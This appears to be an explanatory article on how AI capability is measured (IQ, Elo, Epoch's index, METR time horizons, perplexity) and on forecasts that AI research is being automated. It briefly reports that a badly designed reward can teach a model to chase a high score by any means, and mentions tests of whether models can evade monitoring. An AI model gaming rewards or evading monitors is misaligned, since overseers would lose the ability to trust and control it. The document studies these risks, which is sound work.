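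They proposed universal tests, which would work for people, animals and machines and would define the difficulty of each question mathematically. Hernández-Orallo had already helped to design a test that grades the difficulty of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. People found sequences that needed fewer than 7 instructions trivial and those that needed more than 14 very hard, and their results correlated strongly with their IQs. But the 960-line program did slightly better than people on this test too, so a mathematical definition of difficulty was not enough. The two researchers expected the work to take decades, and Hernández-Orallo has continued it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote.

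The student's program is only partly comparable to current AI models. It could answer only the types of question she had written rules for, whereas current models answer types that nobody wrote rules for, and they also write software and prove theorems. But the program showed that a machine can get an average IQ score with almost none of an average person's other abilities, so those abilities need separate evidence. There is plenty of such evidence for current models, and it is a better guide to their abilities than their IQ scores are.

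### Looking for a general factor in AI models

A single score would be easier to defend if models that did well on one kind of task also did well on others. Several researchers have looked for this pattern by treating models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. Burnell and colleagues found three correlated factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023). Later studies with other sets of benchmarks found one dominant factor (Ilić and Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023; *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026; Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026).

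| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the main factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores, so AI abilities look even more unified than human ones. Part of the difference arises because the main factor explains a larger share when there are fewer tests. If *K* tests all correlate at *r*, that share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*. With *r* = 0.5, it is 60% for five tests and 54% for twelve. This effect is too small to explain a figure of 90%.

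The choice of models matters more. If children aged 4 to 16 took arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing tests and we ignored their ages, the older children would do better at everything, and a huge general factor would appear even if the three skills had little in common among children of the same age. Similarly, later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and developers train larger models with more compute. They also train most models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that absorbs more of this text improves on many benchmarks at once. Companies also tune their models for the same popular benchmarks.

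Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The main factor then explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Release dates therefore don't fully account for the factor, but models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and training. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor might simply reflect the compute used in training. Model size is an incomplete measure of compute because it leaves out the amount of training data, and the evidence on size is mixed. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), but size explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor.

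The samples may also be smaller than they look, because many of the models are not independent of one another. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which are variants of a few originals.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group, which has only four models, is too small for a firm conclusion. The paper also reports that once the general factor is removed, the remaining correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, what remains of each model's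 scores must add up to about zero, which forces an average correlation of around −0.25 whatever the models are like.

A general factor among models, even if real, would show that models differ from one another mainly along one dimension. That dimension could be quite unlike the one along which people differ, so the factor would not put models on the human scale. Ilić and Gignac suggest that "achievement" is a better term than "intelligence" for what the benchmarks measure.

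### Scores as rankings of models

People who use these scores can reply that they only want to know which model is better. VentureBeat reports that business users found AI IQ's charts much easier to follow than tables of benchmark results. AI IQ also plots each model's estimated IQ against its cost, and a buyer can use that chart without believing that any of the models has an IQ. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 cost more than $30 for a standard amount of work, while several models with estimated IQs of 112 to 120 cost between $1 and $5.

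Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models. They cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. Lott's unpublished puzzles gave a similar result for o1, which stayed ahead on questions it could not have memorised. But rankings are reliably stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. Rival companies' models have not trained on exactly the same data, and the difference between a model's training and a person's is far greater.

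A ranking also needs questions that the best model can still get wrong, and Mensa Norway's test has nearly run out of them.

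## Scales that can register ability above the human range

To show that a machine is far above people, a scale has to extend past the best person, and it has to be possible to place people on it. IQ tests can rank people but have almost no room above the best of them. Most alternatives have that room, but it is hard to say where people fall on them.

### Elo ratings

Chess players have a scale with room for both. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it around 1960 to rate players by their results against one another. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, A's expected share of the points is

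E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger player 76% of the points, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual result and K is a constant, usually 10 for the best players. A player who keeps doing better than expected therefore rises until the rating predicts the results.

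The ratio of two Elo ratings is meaningless, as it is for IQs, but a 200-point lead predicts the same average score per game at every level. The scale also has no top, because anyone who regularly beats the highest-rated player gets a higher rating.

Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest official rating of any human. Stockfish, a free program that has long been at or near the top of the computer lists, has a rating of about 3,650 on one of the best known. The difference is about 770 points, so Carlsen at his peak could expect

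1 / (1 + 10^(770/400)) ≈ 1 / (1 + 84) ≈ 1.2%

of the points. In a hundred games, that is about two draws and 98 losses.

This figure is approximate because people and programs play in separate pools. The computer lists come from games between programs, and their link to human ratings depends on how the testers originally set the scale. A direct match would be a poor way to measure a very large gap, because at a lead of 1,500 points the weaker player would score about one point in 5,600 games. The lists instead use a chain of players of intermediate strength, each of whom scores some points against the next.

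A chain works only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats the champion will also beat everyone the champion beats. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found an exception in the board game Go. In 2022 and 2023 they trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to amateurs. One member of the team, a good amateur, then learned the program's strategy and beat top Go programs without help from a computer.

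The larger limitation is that a chess rating covers only chess. An Elo rating for general ability would need contests in many fields and someone to judge who won. Some chatbot leaderboards compute ratings from public votes on which of two answers people prefer. Those ratings measure what voters like, and most voters couldn't tell a correct answer to a research problem from a plausible wrong one.

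### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses much the same mathematics to cover more fields, with benchmarks as the opponents. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The method is a form of item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

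score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the known results.

Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1. One model scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. The formula puts it 10 points above X and 10 points below Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. A second model, tested only on Y, scores 50%, which puts it level with Y and 10 points above the first model. The formula also predicts that it would score about 88% on X. This method can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, even if no single benchmark suits both.

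Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) look like IQs but are unrelated to them. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to a version of GPT-5. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and zero has no special meaning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154 in November 2025, with an interval from about 152 to 158.

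The ECI has no fixed maximum, but it needs benchmarks that are still difficult for the best models. In the example above, improving from 50% to 51% on a benchmark adds 0.4 points, while improving from 98% to 99% adds 7. A few faulty questions can therefore change the ECI a lot when benchmark scores are near 100%. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions in the benchmark MMLU contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Epoch can add harder benchmarks, but someone has to write the questions and know the right answers.

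Putting people on the scale is harder. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes scores from several levels of human test takers, but calls the result "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty rating fits both. The analysis tries four kinds of skill instead of one, which probably describes the differences better but loses the single ranking that made the index attractive.

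A high ECI also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a person's job. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECIs, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the organisation, warns against comparing AECI scores with ECI scores.

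### Time horizons

Hours are easier to understand than points on the ECI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. The length of a task is the time a person needs to do it. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself might need only a few minutes.

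METR first timed people on the tasks, paying them extra for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. Testers failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Leaving out the testers who failed probably makes some difficult tasks look shorter than they are.

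The original tasks came from three collections. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest as 66 single steps of software work, each taking between one and thirty seconds. HCAST contains longer software tasks, and RE-Bench contains problems in machine-learning research on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

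p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, success depends on how many doublings separate the task's length from the 50% horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon. If β is 0.7, the 80% horizon is two doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

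GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. That is about ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every seven months. The pace later increased to about one doubling every four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from the same period, is much less certain, with Understanding AI reporting an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

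The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the longest tasks, so METR has to extrapolate, and the estimate then depends on results from a handful of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set but acknowledged that even this had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Publishers of IQ tests have the same problem with gifted children.

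METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, using estimates of how long people would take to complete the long ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon from tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor measure of ability in work that depends on judgement.

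Equal multiples of human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that longer tasks also tend to need more specialist knowledge, as *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out, but nobody has varied length while holding everything else fixed.

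Horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that this difference in speed does not explain the whole gap. Real tasks also tend to have vaguer instructions and depend on other people's unfinished work.

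Time horizons have a human ceiling because they measure tasks by how long they take people. A problem nobody has ever solved has no measured human time, and a guess of "two centuries" would mean very little. A model with a one-year horizon would be extremely useful, and if it finished a year's work in an afternoon, it would be far faster than people. But the horizon alone would not show that it could do anything people can't, because a person can do a year's work in a year.

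### Perplexity

The next measure needs no human testers. Large language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well they do this. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

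and its perplexity is e^L. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always hesitated between two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of OpenAI's models on company code that they had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model when it began to produce important new mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that later model, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on limits, defined partly by perplexity,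 and not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

The argument for perplexity is that it has kept falling while ordinary benchmarks have been introduced and dropped. It also predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining. But models with the same loss, from which perplexity is calculated, can differ greatly in ability, because companies train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between them.

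Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of the figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
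| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's models had nearly the same loss but AECIs of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also objected that companies could change the number by choosing different training data or a different test format, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This could be more dangerous, since a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means. Kaplan would combine several measures, including an index of capability after all training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

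Comparing companies is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently and each measures loss on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that only the slopes of their curves are comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made a similar objection. Pachocki had acknowledged this problem, and also that the measure does not count gains from step-by-step reasoning.

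Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, can keep falling after the model passes human level. It has a minimum above which it must stay, because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows what that minimum is. As a model approaches it, a tiny drop in perplexity might accompany a large gain in ability.

In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token in ordinary web text, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far below human level at most other things. Language models have therefore been superhuman by this measure for years, and a further fall in loss doesn't show when they overtake people at anything else.

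### Two theoretical definitions

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without choosing particular tests. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that it is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For an agent π, their universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and that gives out rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

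Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because finding K requires checking that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score in 2011 by running simple agents on a random sample of short programs, but this is very far from a test of mathematics or engineering.

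The definition doesn't cap scores at the human level, but it might still fail to show a large lead. Simple environments get most of the weight, so two agents could have almost the same score even if only one of them could do physics. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unusual choice of language could put almost any agent near the top or bottom of the scale.

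François Chollet, a French software engineer, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill at all. A developer can buy skill with more training data, so a high score may show only how much practice a system has had. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

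By this definition, a person who reaches a given standard at chess after 50 games is more intelligent than one who needs 5,000 to reach it. Stockfish would score very low, because it can't learn any other game.

Unlike IQ, this quantity has a meaningful zero, so it could in principle give meaning to a phrase such as "ten times more intelligent". A machine that learned equally well from a tenth of the knowledge and experience would score ten times as high. But nobody knows how to measure that knowledge and experience. A language model has read far more than any person could, and a person starts with whatever evolution built into the brain. Chollet's full formula also relies on the same uncomputable kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's.

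Chollet's practical tests, the ARC-AGI series, are designed to require little prior knowledge. A test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 an early version of o3 solved 76% of the puzzles in a restricted set from ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with much more compute. Leading models solved only a few per cent of ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in March 2025, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions and compares the number of moves a system needs with the number people need. The leading models scored below 1% at its launch, but scores may rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-2.

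These tests have a human ceiling by design, because Chollet and his colleagues choose tasks that ordinary people can do. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks something people have, but a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would mean only that the model learned the games as efficiently as people do.

### Which scales could show a large lead

Elo is the best of these scales for showing that a machine is far above people, as long as the contest has a clear winner. Showing this for general ability would require many such contests, in fields as different as mathematics, engineering, business and persuasion. A large lead in nearly all of them would be strong evidence of superintelligence, even without a fair way to average the ratings. The ECI could help show how far newer models are ahead of older ones, but it can place people reliably only where they have taken the same benchmarks.

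A handicap would make the size of a machine's lead over people easier to understand. Chess players have long evened out a game by removing one of the stronger player's pieces or giving the weaker player more time. Researchers could likewise give people extra weeks or colleagues until they matched a machine that worked alone for an hour. If ten experts needed a month, the size of the lead would be clear for that kind of work. If no number of experts could match the machine in any amount of time, the handicap would have no finite value, and the machine would be well above people.

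## The case that superhuman AI arrives within a few years

Forecasters who expect superhuman AI soon usually define it by what an AI company would give up to keep its AI, rather than by a score. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which puts it at or just below superintelligence.

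Some leaders of large AI companies have given similar dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

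These companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts, because investors will pay more for a company that may soon own a superhuman researcher. But that interest doesn't explain everything their leaders say. Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to automate its research fully and safely. The AI Futures Project has no AI to sell, but it wants a pause in development, and short timelines make a pause look more urgent.

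### From coding to superintelligence

An AI company makes progress by writing code, running experiments and deciding which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over the coding first. At the stage it calls Automated Coder (AC), the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automating coding alone would speed up research only moderately. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's output, because the other half would take as long as before.

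AI would therefore also need research judgement, or "research taste": the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right lessons from them. Experiments use scarce computing power, so a researcher with better judgement learns more from the same amount. AI with both skills would be a SAR. A company could run thousands of copies of it day and night and have them design their successor. The successor would be a better researcher and design the next version sooner. This is recursive self-improvement, which Good described in 1965. The copies could also work out how to train AI for medicine, engineering or law, so superintelligence might follow soon after SAR.

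How soon superintelligence arrives depends on whether better researchers can keep ahead of the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which it arrives in about a year. The model assumes that better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, argued in 2018 that the process would start gradually. Someone will build AI that is mediocre at AI research before anyone builds AI that is excellent at it, and even the mediocre version will speed up research a little. If he is right, a measurable speed-up should appear well before a SAR does. In 2023, he thought the process would probably take more than a few years to finish. He put the chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors around the Sun, at 15% by 2030 and 40%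 by 2040.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examined the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

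METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

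Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Including unreleased models raises it. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

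A speed-up supports the case for an early SAR only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

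Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap. Outsiders can argue about the AECI result because it is public, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80%.

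There are reasons to trust that judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its staff had initially thought a large acceleration unlikely, because new discoveries get harder to make and progress depends on growing amounts of compute. Most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data, though some disagreement remained. METR also criticised Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

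METR warned that the estimate could still be too high. The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the AECI has sometimes understated changes in what models can do in practice.

### Evidence from OpenAI

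One company's data might reflect that company's circumstances. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration but do not determine how much AI contributed. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

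OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would make the improvement look larger than it is, or they may have trusted better agents with harder tasks, which would make it look smaller.

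Success varies widely by type of work. The figures below come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Research task | Completed by agents unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
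| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. When asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

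But the company's overall progress does not show a doubling. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17% faster. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different models and periods. Epoch also found that progress sped up in 2024, when AI could not yet do much research, so a faster rise in the index is not by itself evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

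OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures its models' error in predicting text, has changed much more sharply. Zvi notes that it hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI itself reports a steep acceleration in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the loss curve may result from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and the sample of unseen text is small.

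Even if the change is real, AI did not cause most of it. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only "in a smaller part" to automation. The fall in loss shows that progress can accelerate, which counters the objection that AI was running out of improvements, but it is little evidence of whether AI is now improving itself.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI's contribution to research could grow suddenly, as it did in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, but important results began to arrive only when it upgraded to a model with a lower loss. Pachocki considers a similar surge of discoveries in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. But new training methods, unlike proofs, have to be tested in experiments,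 which take time and chips.

### How much faster researchers work

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

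In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticised an earlier survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR's own study of software developers found that AI sped up their work by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the fourfold gain that staff had reported earlier in the year. It says that such a gain would make AI as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. It describes this as very unlikely, but says that superhuman AI should be expected much sooner if it were true.

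In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated the gain without relying on self-reports, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If researchers still spend half their time coding, as they did before AI, they code eight times faster while their other work is no faster. In a standard economic model, that makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. But if extra code is of little use without more of the other work, they will spend less time coding. They would then have to code about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code, and would be about 2.7 times as productive overall. The weak point is the code count, which overstates the increase in useful work if AI writes longer programs or ones that matter less.

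Faster researchers also do not speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because they share a limited supply of chips for experiments. If progress rose with the square root of research labour, for example, a company would need four times the labour to go twice as fast. A real 12-fold gain in labour would then make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's whole range. METR's factor of two therefore implies more than a doubling of research labour, but a smaller gain than the staff polls would suggest.

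### Research judgement

Coding is the part of research that AI has gone furthest in automating, but the next step in the argument requires judgement as well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by researchers sceptical of rapid change, describes a direct test of this. The test used the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, written down by the researchers who had worked on them. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them, and the same researchers reviewed the results.

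The reviewers rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing direction. They finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But OpenAI's researchers describe the same weakness. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety still credited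 people with every idea they named. One researcher believed people were better at judging which ideas deserved attention but had no confidence this would last.

Naam objects that forecasters rely on tests that are much easier than real research. He calculates that the time horizon the index predicts at 80% success is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own work indicate, and 41 times as long as Google's figures indicate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every four months, as on METR's tests, they would be only about 20 months behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, and if this continues, the delay could be far longer. But four months is a short time from which to judge a trend, whether progress appears slow or fast.

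### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combines such evidence in a computer model. The model is built around effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company can double it by using twice as much calculation or by finding a method that needs half as much. The model estimates how much effective compute each milestone requires and when the leading company will have it. In the model, better AI speeds up research, which improves the software and so raises effective compute, which produces better AI. Because nobody knows the right values for the model's assumptions, the project runs it many times with different ones and calculates probabilities from the spread of dates.

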